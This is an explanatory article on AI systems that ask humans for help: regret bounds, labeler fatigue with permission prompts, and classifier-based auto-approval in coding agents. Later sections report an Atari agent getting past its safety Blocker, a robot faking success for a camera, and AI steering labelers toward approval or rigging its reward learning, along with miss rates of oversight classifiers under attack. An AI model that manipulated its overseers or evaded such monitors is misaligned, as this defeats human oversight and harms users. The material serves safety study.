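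Each action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means any harm that nobody can repair. The AI tries to maximise the *product* of its payoffs, because this is its chance of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe. An AI with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has an average payoff of 0.999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

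Plaut and colleagues measure the AI's *regret*:

regret = labeler's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps − AI's chance over the same steps

Most learning theory requires only that the *average* regret per step go to zero as the number of steps grows. A system that poisons 100 people while serving a million burritos does well by that standard. Plaut and colleagues require both the *total* regret and the share of steps at which the AI asks for help to go to zero.

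The AI learns only from the labeler's replies. It never observes its payoffs, because in real life people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

### Local generalization

To act without asking, the AI relies on local generalization, which Plaut and colleagues state as an inequality. They assume that there is some number L such that, for all situations x and x′ and at every step t:

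|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖

- x is the AI's current situation, described as a list of *n* numbers, and x′ is another situation.
- π is the labeler's policy, so π(x) is what the labeler would do now and π(x′) is what they would do in the other situation.
- μₜ(x, y) is the payoff at step t for taking action y in situation x.
- ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations.
- L sets how quickly old advice loses its value as the distance grows.

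Suppose an AI cooks chicken for burritos, and only the thickness of the meat varies. A labeler told it to cook a 20 mm piece for 12 minutes. It now has a 21 mm piece, for which the labeler would say 13 minutes. If L is 0.001 per millimetre, cooking the new piece for 12 minutes instead of 13 lowers the chance of avoiding food poisoning by at most 0.001. The labeler can choose different times for different thicknesses, as long as using the old time for a slightly different thickness isn't much worse.

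Without an assumption like this, any departure from the labeler's choice could be fatal, so the AI would again have to match the labeler every time. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible in their setting, even when the labeler's policy is fairly simple.

### Why similarity alone isn't enough

Their first main result is that if an AI asks questions at a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret goes to 1 as T grows. This means that in some environments the AI is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though a perfectly safe labeler exists. This remains true even if the AI knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

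The proof divides the possible situations into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges and slightly dangerous in the middle. Which action is safe throughout varies independently from section to section. The AI therefore can't use an answer from one section to infer the safe action in another, and it has to guess wherever it hasn't asked.

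Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. At least 90% of the sections get no question, and the AI guesses wrong at about half the steps in them, or at least 450,000 steps. Each wrong action carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the AI with less than a 1 in 50,000 chance of avoiding it.

The proof needs more sections than questions but far fewer sections than steps. With a million sections, local generalization would make each wrong action a hundred times less risky, and the AI would survive about 88% of the time.

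This result weakens the case for relying on a distance trigger alone. Every wrong action in the example could be close to a situation the AI has asked about, and none is very dangerous, but their harm adds up, so the AI also needs a way to make wrong actions rare.

### An algorithm that asks less and less

Wrong actions become rare if the labeler's policy isn't too complicated. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class and that one of two further conditions holds.

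The first condition is that the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is correct and the learner sees every answer. The second condition weakens this to a finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of choices. But it also requires the situations to be *smooth*, meaning they can't be too concentrated in a small part of the space.

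Suppose the chicken AI's labeler cooks thin pieces briefly and thick pieces for longer, with a cutoff somewhere between 10 and 30 mm. The class of possible cutoffs has VC dimension 1, but its Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep presenting a thickness halfway between the largest known thin piece and the smallest known thick one. Smooth situations rule out this strategy, since pieces of chicken rarely land in an ever-shrinking gap.

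The algorithm works as follows for a choice between two actions:

1. The AI makes a finite list of policies that together closely approximate every policy in the class. It gives them all the same weight.
2. At each step, it asks the labeler with a small fixed probability, whatever the situation. It then lowers the weight of every policy that would have chosen a different action.
3. At the other steps, it draws a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and considers the action that this policy proposes.
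4. Before acting, it searches its stored answers for the most similar situation in which the labeler chose that *same* action.
5. If even that situation is too far away, the AI asks, does what the labeler says and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

Step 4 is stricter than an ordinary novelty test. If the policy proposes 12 minutes for a 21 mm piece, the AI needs a nearby case in which the labeler said 12 minutes. A 21.1 mm piece for which the labeler said 13 minutes doesn't help.

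The random questions limit how often the AI's action differs from the labeler's, and the distance test limits the loss from each difference. The total loss from these differences is at most their number times L times the largest distance allowed. For example, 1,000 differences with L = 0.01 and a maximum distance of 0.001 cause a total loss of at most 0.01. Plaut and colleagues prove that a suitable distance threshold makes both the total regret and the query rate go to zero as T grows. They extend the result to more than two actions by learning a separate yes-or-no rule for each action.

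The total goes to zero as T grows, even though risks only accumulate over time, because the AI knows T from the start and sets its threshold accordingly. An AI that will run for longer uses a smaller distance, so it is more careful from its first step and asks more questions in total, though at a smaller share of its steps.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), improved the limit on questions but slightly weakened the limit on regret. Its limits on total regret and on the query rate both shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2*n* + 2)), where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation. The table shows only this factor and omits the other terms in the limits, which depend on the problem.

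| Measurements (*n*) | Factor after a million steps | Steps until the factor is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 10^24 |
| 20 | 72% | 10^84 |

With twenty measurements, the guarantee means very little on any human timescale. These are worst-case limits, and the algorithm may do much better in practice, but designers who count on that are relying on experience rather than the theorem. Plaut and colleagues note that such a steep dependence on *n* is typical of methods that learn from distances.

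The 2024 algorithm is also impractical to run as written, because it has to keep a weight for every policy on its list. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and an approximation error of 1%, the proof allows for about 10^36 policies. The distance test is the easiest part to reuse, because it needs only a score for how unfamiliar a situation is, which many existing anomaly detectors provide. The AI doesn't need to know L.

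### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 paper is only about avoiding catastrophe, so an AI could meet its standard and accomplish nothing. The paper also compares the AI and the labeler in the same situations. Suppose a kitchen robot locks itself in a storeroom at the first step. The labeler couldn't do anything useful in there either, so from then on the robot does as well as the labeler would in its place, even though it makes no burritos.

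The 2025 paper adds rewards for doing the task and lets each action affect later situations, sometimes permanently. The AI and the labeler start in the same place and then follow separate paths. The robot in the storeroom is now compared with a labeler who is still in the kitchen, so its regret keeps growing.

Learning by trial and error can't solve this problem in general. Plaut and colleagues illustrate why with an agent facing two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't tell them apart without going through one, and then it can't return. A labeler who knows the right door can identify it for the agent by answering one question.

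The first of the new proof's three stages converts any learner that normally sees every answer into one that asks only at random steps. The second adds the distance test, so that the learner avoids catastrophe. Designers can therefore start from any learner that performs well enough when mistakes are harmless.

The third stage shows that the resulting algorithm, unchanged, also earns nearly as much reward as the labeler. This is surprising because an AI can often avoid disaster by sitting still and earning nothing. But an algorithm that always sat still would fail where sitting still is fatal, such as in the driver's seat of a moving car. Since the algorithm never observes its payoffs, its safety guarantee holds simultaneously for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs that represent the chances of moving from one situation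 to another. An AI that does well on those payoffs will tend to end up in the same kinds of situations as the labeler.

The guarantee for rewards is weaker than the one for catastrophe, because total regret may keep growing while the average per step goes to zero. But the guarantee holds when there are infinitely many possible situations and the agent cannot start again. Two earlier results from 2019, by Maillard and colleagues and by Vanessa Kosoy, allowed irreversible actions and outside help but assumed a finite number of situations, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one.

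### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that keeps a set of models of how the world works instead of measuring similarity. It gives each model a probability, which it updates as it observes more. When it plans, it considers a group of the more probable models and picks the plan with the best worst-case result across them. A pessimism setting controls how many models are in the group.

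Suppose a kitchen AI has three models of a new oven (these numbers are invented). It assigns 60% probability to the first, in which using the oven earns a reward of 10, and 30% to the second, in which it earns 8. It assigns the remaining 10% to the third, in which the oven starts a fire and the reward is 0. Using the old stove earns 7 under all three models. An AI that considers only the first two models uses the oven, because the worst reward it expects is 8, which is still more than 7. A more pessimistic AI also considers the third model and uses the stove.

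A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it could stay with the stove forever. Cohen and Hutter therefore let it sometimes defer to a mentor, who may use the oven and show what happens. They prove that the agent's expected performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if nobody has listed the events to avoid.

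That last result is close to what people want from a conservative concept, but it depends on the agent's models much as KWIK learning depends on its hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues object that the Bayesian approach needs a prior that includes the true model of the world, or something near it, and that updating the probabilities is infeasible in complex environments. A short list of possible worlds would make the calculation feasible but is unrealistic. They still think it is too early to abandon Bayesian methods.

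The choice between the two approaches depends on which assumption is easier to satisfy. A model of the world can represent that a tiny amount of ricin is deadly, which a crude measure of distance would miss. But an anomaly detector can flag a strange burrito without any theory of what might be wrong with it.

### What the theorems take for granted

Plaut and colleagues guarantee that the AI will be nearly as safe as the labeler, but this doesn't ensure safety if the labeler is unsafe. An AI that does exactly as badly as an unsafe labeler has no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that if nobody can supply an almost perfectly safe labeler for an application, it may be better not to use AI for it.

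The AI also isn't guaranteed to become much better than the labeler. Kosoy's agent, which is also Bayesian, can eventually reach the best possible performance with a mediocre labeler, but only if the labeler never does anything unsafe and sometimes happens to choose the best action. If a cautious labeler never tried the new oven, the agent would keep using the stove.

These theorems assume that the labeler's policy is fixed, so the same situation always gets the same reply, no matter how many questions the AI has asked or how it has behaved. A person who gets tired, learns something new or responds to how the AI words its question doesn't meet this condition. The theorems also assume that the policy belongs to the class the designers chose, which is another form of the KWIK assumption. A class broad enough to include a real person's judgment may be too broad for the limits to be useful.

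The measure of similarity has to suit the task. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-rays, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply just above 3 mm, local generalization would fail under a description that recorded size as a single number. They say a better description would treat the two spots as very different, and that the AI doesn't need this description as long as it can recognise unfamiliar cases.

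But the agent in CoinRun lacked this ability, and so does any AI that gives a safe burrito and a poisoned one the same description. The distance between the two burritos is then zero, so local generalization would require the labeler's advice for the safe one to work equally well for the poisoned one, and no value of L makes that true.

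## The cost and limited supply of human answers

The theorems count questions as if answering them were free. In practice each answer takes up somebody's time, and the AI may have nothing to do until it arrives. Over one day:

labeling time = number of cases × share the AI asks about × minutes per answer

waiting time = number of cases × share the AI asks about × minutes from question to answer

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer where it can act without asking. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and the other 720 would each interrupt the user for approval. If a team's agents took those 10,000 actions in a day, and each request waited five minutes before someone spent half a minute answering it (these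 times are invented), the team would spend six hours answering and the agents would spend a total of 66 hours waiting.

- Labeling: 10,000 × 7.2% × 0.5 = 360 minutes, or 6 hours.
- Waiting: 10,000 × 7.2% × 5.5 = 3,960 minutes, or 66 hours, spread over all the agents.

One person would spend most of a working day on approvals. Answering twice as fast would save three hours of that person's time but hardly reduce the waiting. Checking for questions twice as often would save 30 hours of waiting but interrupt the person more. Asking about fewer cases reduces both the time spent answering and the waiting.

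### Four and a half hours of Atari

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) made an early measurement of this labor in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn Atari games by trial and error without causing a single catastrophe. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any catastrophic action. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, at full speed.

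Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one event in each game to count as a catastrophe.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | the paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | no catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | the agent shoots its own barriers | no catastrophes |
| Road Runner | the agent dies on Level 1 | deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

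Without any oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

Road Runner was harder because the agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of Level 1 than by playing Level 2. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed these deaths because the position looked unlike the others, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. This cut the death rate by a factor of 20, but the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

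Saunders and colleagues also worked out how the labor would grow on harder tasks:

labor = seconds per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed 120 catastrophes. That comes to a little over four hours of labeling. But once the agent had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If it had attempted them that rarely from the start, the labeling would have taken 110 days around the clock. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the researchers estimated that labeling would take at least a year.

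A conservative AI has the same problem. It rarely proposes anything terrible, so a person has to watch it for a long time before seeing enough bad cases to train a classifier to detect them.

Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the person rest while the agent stays in familiar places, and calling them back when it is about to enter a new room. The query trigger, the program that controls when to call the person, must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Researchers have since handed more of the supervision to software. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a system for training agents in the real world, a second learned agent controls when to step in, what correction to make and when to hand control back. A person can still take over for safety. Language models have also reduced the number of examples needed, because a classifier built on one can start from written rules instead of 120 observed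 catastrophes.

### What users do with permission prompts

Most current evidence about human answers comes from coding agents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 production agent systems asked users to approve individual operations as of April 2026. They note that one request to rework code can trigger dozens of prompts.

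Users approve nearly all the commands Claude Code asks them about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. Most commands are routine and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, so they do read some of its questions.

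To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic was also comparing them with a product it was about to make the default. The drop during sessions suggests fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who read them least. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous.

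The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they have stopped approving every step and now intervene when something goes wrong. That is sensible for code that can be restored, but not when the harm is irreversible, as when someone has eaten a poisoned burrito.

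Other users avoid the questions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, according to Anthropic, and nearly half of command-line users have written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI also let it run any command beginning with "python".

### How much a yes tells the AI

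A yes is informative only if the person would probably have said no to a bad case. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous and the reviewer approves all the safe ones. If the reviewer also approves all the dangerous ones, an approved command still has a 1 in 100 chance of being dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused | Chance that an approved command is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer (invented) | 90% | 0.10% |
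| Average tester | 13.6% | 0.87% |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | about 5% | 0.95% |

The chance was 1% before anybody looked, so a tired tester's approval gives the AI almost no information. But the AI's update rule widens the concept as far as it would after a careful yes. If a labeler approves everything, the concept becomes as wide as the AI's questions allow, which in the number example means all odd numbers.

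Even a careful reviewer who approves 97% of prompts gives the AI few of the refusals it needs to find where the concept ends. At that rate, collecting 120 refusals takes about 4,000 prompts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If a prompt appeared every two minutes of use, collecting the refusals would take nearly seven weeks, and the user would reach the fiftieth prompt in under two hours.

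Unnecessary questions can also make the other answers worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some number of questions, C, and then gets steadily less reliable:

reliability after ℓ questions = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 questions. The chance of catching one falls to 50% by question 50 and stays at 20% from question 65. Turan simulated this reviewer on 125 agent actions. When the guard asked about all of them, 57% of the dangerous actions got through. At the best setting, the guard asked about 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

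No people took part in this simulation, and its result follows from the shape of the curve that Turan assumed. Anthropic's testers give some support to the downward slope, but they started at 17% instead of 100%. If real reviewers tire like this, an AI that asks about every slightly unfamiliar case could be less safe than one that asks only about the strangest ones.

### Several agents and one person

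Agents that share a labeler compete for that person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a group of agents, each missing one fact. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also have a question waiting for the person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, notifications and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimise the total.

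An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works. In one example, the person is available half the time, and the agent has a 50% chance of finding the fact itself. Giving the agent one unit of other work raises the chance that the person will have to answer from 50% to 75%, because the agent's best policy is then to ask immediately. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

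The best order for answering questions depends on which other questions are waiting. Suppose task A is urgent and there is a 75% chance that the fact it needs will be found in the records, while task B is less urgent and the chance is 10%. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A's question first. But if there is also a task C whose fact isn't in any record, the person should answer B's question first, because A's fact will probably be found in the records, leaving the person free to answer C's question.

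Wang and colleagues designed a policy that estimates such effects by solving each task, and each pair of tasks, exactly. In simulations of 864 groups of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible. It was 18% lower than the cost of always asking and 29% lower than the cost of searching once before asking.

Language-model agents then chose suppliers for a purchase, with a script playing the person and always giving the right answer. When the scripted person was available a quarter of the time, the policy saved 27% with cheap searches and 11% with expensive ones, compared with always asking. When the person was always available, it saved 6% with cheap searches and nothing with expensive ones. The savings varied widely between runs, and each setting had only ten groups of tasks.

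The simulated person never gets tired or makes a mistake. The agents also lack facts, whereas a conservative AI often lacks permission. Old records can't show whether a user would approve something nobody has considered, so a novel case is like task C. Agents that share a person should therefore look up ordinary facts themselves and save the person's attention for cases only a person can settle.

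### Batches and plans

An AI can also collect its questions and ask them together. Suppose a user needs half a minute to answer each question and two minutes to get back to work after each interruption. Twenty questions then take 50 minutes if asked separately and 12 if asked in one sitting. The user can also compare similar cases side by side, which makes gradual drift easier to notice. However, the AI waits longer for its first answers, and a very long batch could tire the user as much as separate prompts would.

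Asking during planning lets the AI collect questions before it needs the answers. The user can judge the whole plan while all of it can still be changed, and a few questions about unusual steps can replace dozens of prompts. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so at that rate collecting 120 rejections would take about 310 plans instead of 4,000 prompts. Some of those rejections will be less useful for safety, because people also reject plans that are merely clumsy.

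Wang, Li and Tian point out that agents discover new subgoals while they work, so users can't list every permission beforehand. For example, a user may approve a plan to buy tortillas without knowing that the shop has only an unfamiliar kind. The AI still has to notice when a step goes beyond what the user approved.

### Models that answer for the user

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to prompt fatigue mainly by having a model answer most questions instead of the user. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files and edit the current project freely, while a classifier checks riskier actions. As Anthropic describes it, a quick filter errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reconsiders what the filter flags. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

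Auto mode launched on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In August 2026 Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps.

OpenAI's version, Auto-review, has a separate agent judge each request to leave the sandbox. In the illustration with 720 requests, it approves 713 and denies seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asks the user about the other three. With the times assumed earlier, this cuts the day's labeling from six hours to a minute and a half.

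| Classifier | Test | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, earlier version | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 83% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | the commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 89% |
| Auto-review | artificial cases of overeager agents | 90.3% |

These are the companies' own figures, from different tests, but they still suggest that a classifier is much better than a person who has stopped reading the prompts. Simon Willison agreed on his blog that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

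Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because people who choose different modes may do different work, and a model did the grading. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

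### Whether a predicted yes can widen the concept

Auto mode and Auto-review use a model to determine whether one action may go ahead. Using such a model to widen a concept is riskier, because each yes it predicts would become a new positive example and affect later cases.

Prediction works best on familiar cases, where the concept hardly needs to widen. If a predictor has learned only from the labeled examples, storing its answer for a novel case would widen the concept automatically, which Flint and colleagues distrusted.

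A language model's training text covers corn tortillas and ricin, so its prediction can reflect facts that five sample burritos don't reveal. The model has much less information about what a particular user wants. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The classifier also sometimes treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one, which widens the concept of what the user approved too far after a yes. Anthropic hasn't found a change to the instructions that fixes this without making the classifier worse overall.

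To help supply the missing information, *SAFETY SENTRY* gave its guard short profiles of users. One profile might ask for confirmation before anything irreversible, while another might approve certain routine work in advance. The guard learned to treat the same action differently for different users. But the users were invented and two language models produced the labels, so much of the training taught the guard to predict those models' labels. The researchers settled the models' disagreements and checked the whole test set.

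Occasional human checks, like those in Christiano's variant, would catch some mistakes. Suppose a predictor wrongly approves one case in 1,000, and a person carefully reviews a random 1% of all cases. On average, the person will find the first mistake after the predictor has judged 100,000 cases. Random checks can show that a predictor is often wrong about chicken burritos, but they will probably miss a single burrito that contains ricin.

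A deliberate search for failures works better. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, created attacks that got past auto mode, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against some of them. On other attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had missed before and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Learning from one failure can thus help prevent others, but a 7% miss rate is still far too high for an AI that makes burritos.

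Predicted answers are safest to use when a predicted no can stop an action immediately, but a predicted yes can only let a familiar, reversible action go ahead once and isn't stored as an example. A novel case should go to a person even when the predictor is confident, and only that person's yes should widen the concept. This would still save most of the labor if most questions are routine. The query trigger has to detect novelty without relying on the predictor's confidence, since the Blocker in Road Runner failed on a position unlike any it had seen.

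### Competing with a system that doesn't wait

An AI that waits for people may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some users already bypass Claude Code's permission checks because they prefer speed. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans produce about 25% more proposed code changes, although the people who adopted it may already have been more productive.

But a cautious AI can ask a person far fewer than 720 questions a day. If novel cases raised the number of questions left after automatic review from 3 to 30, a person would need 15 minutes to answer them. The agents would wait less than three hours in total, and they could do other work during much of that time.

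Whether a question is worth asking depends on the chance of harm, the chance that the person notices it, and the size of the loss. Suppose a question takes five and a half minutes and a disaster would mean losing 1,000 hours of work. If the person catches 90% of dangerous actions, asking is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1 in 10,000. With Anthropic's average tester, the threshold is about 1 in 1,500. Careful reviewers make waiting for an answer easier to justify, and it is easier for them to stay careful when the AI asks fewer questions.

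Companies already accept some delay when the risk is higher. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy that lets low-risk everyday actions run without interruption but stops higher-risk actions for review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The objection is stronger when somebody else would suffer the loss. A company has a good reason to make its agent wait if the agent might delete the company's own database. If the agent might harm strangers instead, the company gets all of the time saved and may pay for little of the damage. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision rather than an inevitable result of greater capability. Developers can build agents that wait, but customers can still buy faster ones. When the harm falls on outsiders,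 companies will probably keep waiting only if liability or regulation imposes the same delay on their competitors.

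## How an AI could steer the questions or the answers

So far, the AI has taken the labeler's answers as they come. But an AI that may act only after a yes does better when it gets more yeses, and it has some control over how many it gets. *Steering* means influencing which questions the labeler gets, how the AI presents them or how the labeler answers, in order to get a preferred label. A yes obtained by steering widens the concept as much as a yes the labeler gave after careful thought.

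An AI should choose its questions for what it can learn from them, but it can steer by choosing them for the answers it expects. Suppose two cooks can answer for a kitchen, and one of them approves nearly everything. An AI that always asks the easygoing cook will get more yeses. It can also skip a question that would probably get a no, if it can do the task without asking. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a learning method that repeats whatever has worked will come to favour the easygoing cook, even if all it stores about the cooks is how well things went after it asked each of them.

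An AI could also choose what the labeler sees. A description that mentions the fresh tortilla but omits an odd preservative will probably get a yes more often than a full one. Chelsea Finn's robot did something similar when it held a block so that the block appeared in the camera images to be in the slot. Its training rewarded the image, so the robot did this without any notion of deceiving anyone.

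Finally, an AI can change what the labeler wants. If it talks the labeler into liking dangerously hot burritos, their later yes is sincere, so asking again will get the same answer. An AI needs some understanding of the person to do this on purpose, but training can also produce this behavior without the AI intending it, by reinforcing whichever replies happened to come before approval.

### The strawberry and the button

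Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, explains why even an AI that learns perfectly from its labels might steer. In the example, people want an AI to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal, and a second presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Later, the AI supplies the objects and she keeps pressing the button. The AI could learn either of two goals.

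| Case | Is there a strawberry? | Does she press the button? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strawberry | yes | yes | yes |
| A scarf | no | no | no |
| A scarf, but she slips and hits the button | no | yes | yes |
| A realistic plastic strawberry | no | yes | yes |

If training contains only cases like the top two, both goals fit all the labels. Wherever the goals differ, the label matches the button, because the AI gets its labels from button presses.

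Yudkowsky describes a chain of causes that runs from the strawberry farm to the strawberry, the pedestal, the second person's eyes, her judgment and her finger. A concept about a late step in the chain also covers the earlier steps, because a real strawberry is one of the things that make her press, but a concept about strawberries can't explain her slip. As an AI gets better at predicting labels, its concept will therefore tend to shift from the strawberry to the person. The problem may stay hidden during development if the AI understands strawberries long before it understands people.

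Asking more questions can make this worse. Suppose the AI tests which goal people meant by putting a plastic strawberry on the pedestal. The person with the button presses it, so the test favours the wrong goal. Adding a third person who can overrule her doesn't solve this, because a capable AI can learn to predict or get round that person too. Yudkowsky thinks the AI may instead have to describe the two goals in words, or describe an imagined case from several points of view, and ask which goal people meant.

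Conservatism helps somewhat. If every approved strawberry came from a supermarket, a conservative AI will go to the supermarket instead of building a robot that runs over and presses the button. It is less clear that conservatism would stop the AI from buying a plastic strawberry there.

Designers could also forbid the concept from depending on the AI's model of the labeler. Yudkowsky worries that the AI's concept of a strawberry might then become complex enough to contain a hidden model of the labeler's reactions. He suggests, among other things, capping the concept's complexity once the AI has learned it well enough. A learner that tolerates a few errors for the sake of a simpler rule should also do better here than one that discards every hypothesis contradicted by a label. It can treat one labeling mistake as noise, but not a large number of convincing fakes.

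### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyses agents that learn what to aim for while already pursuing it. Its main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn as a banker, so the child would do better if the answer were "banker".

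The same problem can arise in the kitchen. An AI can ask either Ana or Ben whether corn burritos count as burritos, and the first answer is final. The AI earns 10 points if they count and 1 point if they don't. It expects a 90% chance that Ana will say yes and a 40% chance that Ben will. These figures are invented.

| Action | Expected label (chance that corn counts) | Expected points |
|---|---|---|
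| Ask Ana | 90% | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 |
| Ask Ben | 40% | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 1 = 4.6 |

An AI that maximises points asks Ana. Its choice of cook changes the expected label by 50 percentage points, and it would still choose Ana if Ben knew far more about burritos.

To state this generally, let a history *h* be a full record of what the AI did and observed, and let a policy π be its rule for choosing actions. The learning process assigns each history a probability that the label is yes. The process is *unriggable* if the expected label

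Σ P(*h* | π) × P(yes | *h*), summed over all histories *h*,

is the same for every policy, both at the start and from any later point. Otherwise it is *riggable*. (Armstrong and colleagues define this for the average reward function, which comes to the same thing when there are only two possible labels with different rewards.)

An *uninfluenceable* process meets a stricter condition. Something outside the AI's control must fix the probability of each label in every possible world *w*, so that

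P(yes | *h*) = Σ P(yes | *w*) × P(*w* | *h*), summed over all worlds *w*.

The AI can then learn which world it is in by asking questions, but its questions can't change the right label in that world. Whether the kitchen AI's learning process meets these conditions depends on what the AI believes about the cooks.

| Belief about the cooks | Expected label, asking Ana | Expected label, asking Ben | Learning process |
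|---|---|---|---|
| They always agree, and yes and no are equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Each says yes with 50% probability, independently | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| Ana will say yes and Ben will say no | 100% | 0% | riggable |

With independent cooks, the AI can't raise the expected label, but it can still affect the label. In a world where Ana would say yes and Ben would say no, corn counts only if the AI asks Ana. The label isn't settled before the AI chooses whom to ask, so the process is influenceable.

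Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an average over fixed facts doesn't depend on what the AI does. The converse holds only in a limited sense. If the set of possible worlds is large enough, every unriggable process has the same expected rewards as some uninfluenceable one, but the matching process can use odd reward functions. In the example of the child with independent parents, it sometimes counts the banker's reward one and a half times and subtracts half of the doctor's.

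An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess. A coin toss will determine whether it plays white or black, and its goal should be for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

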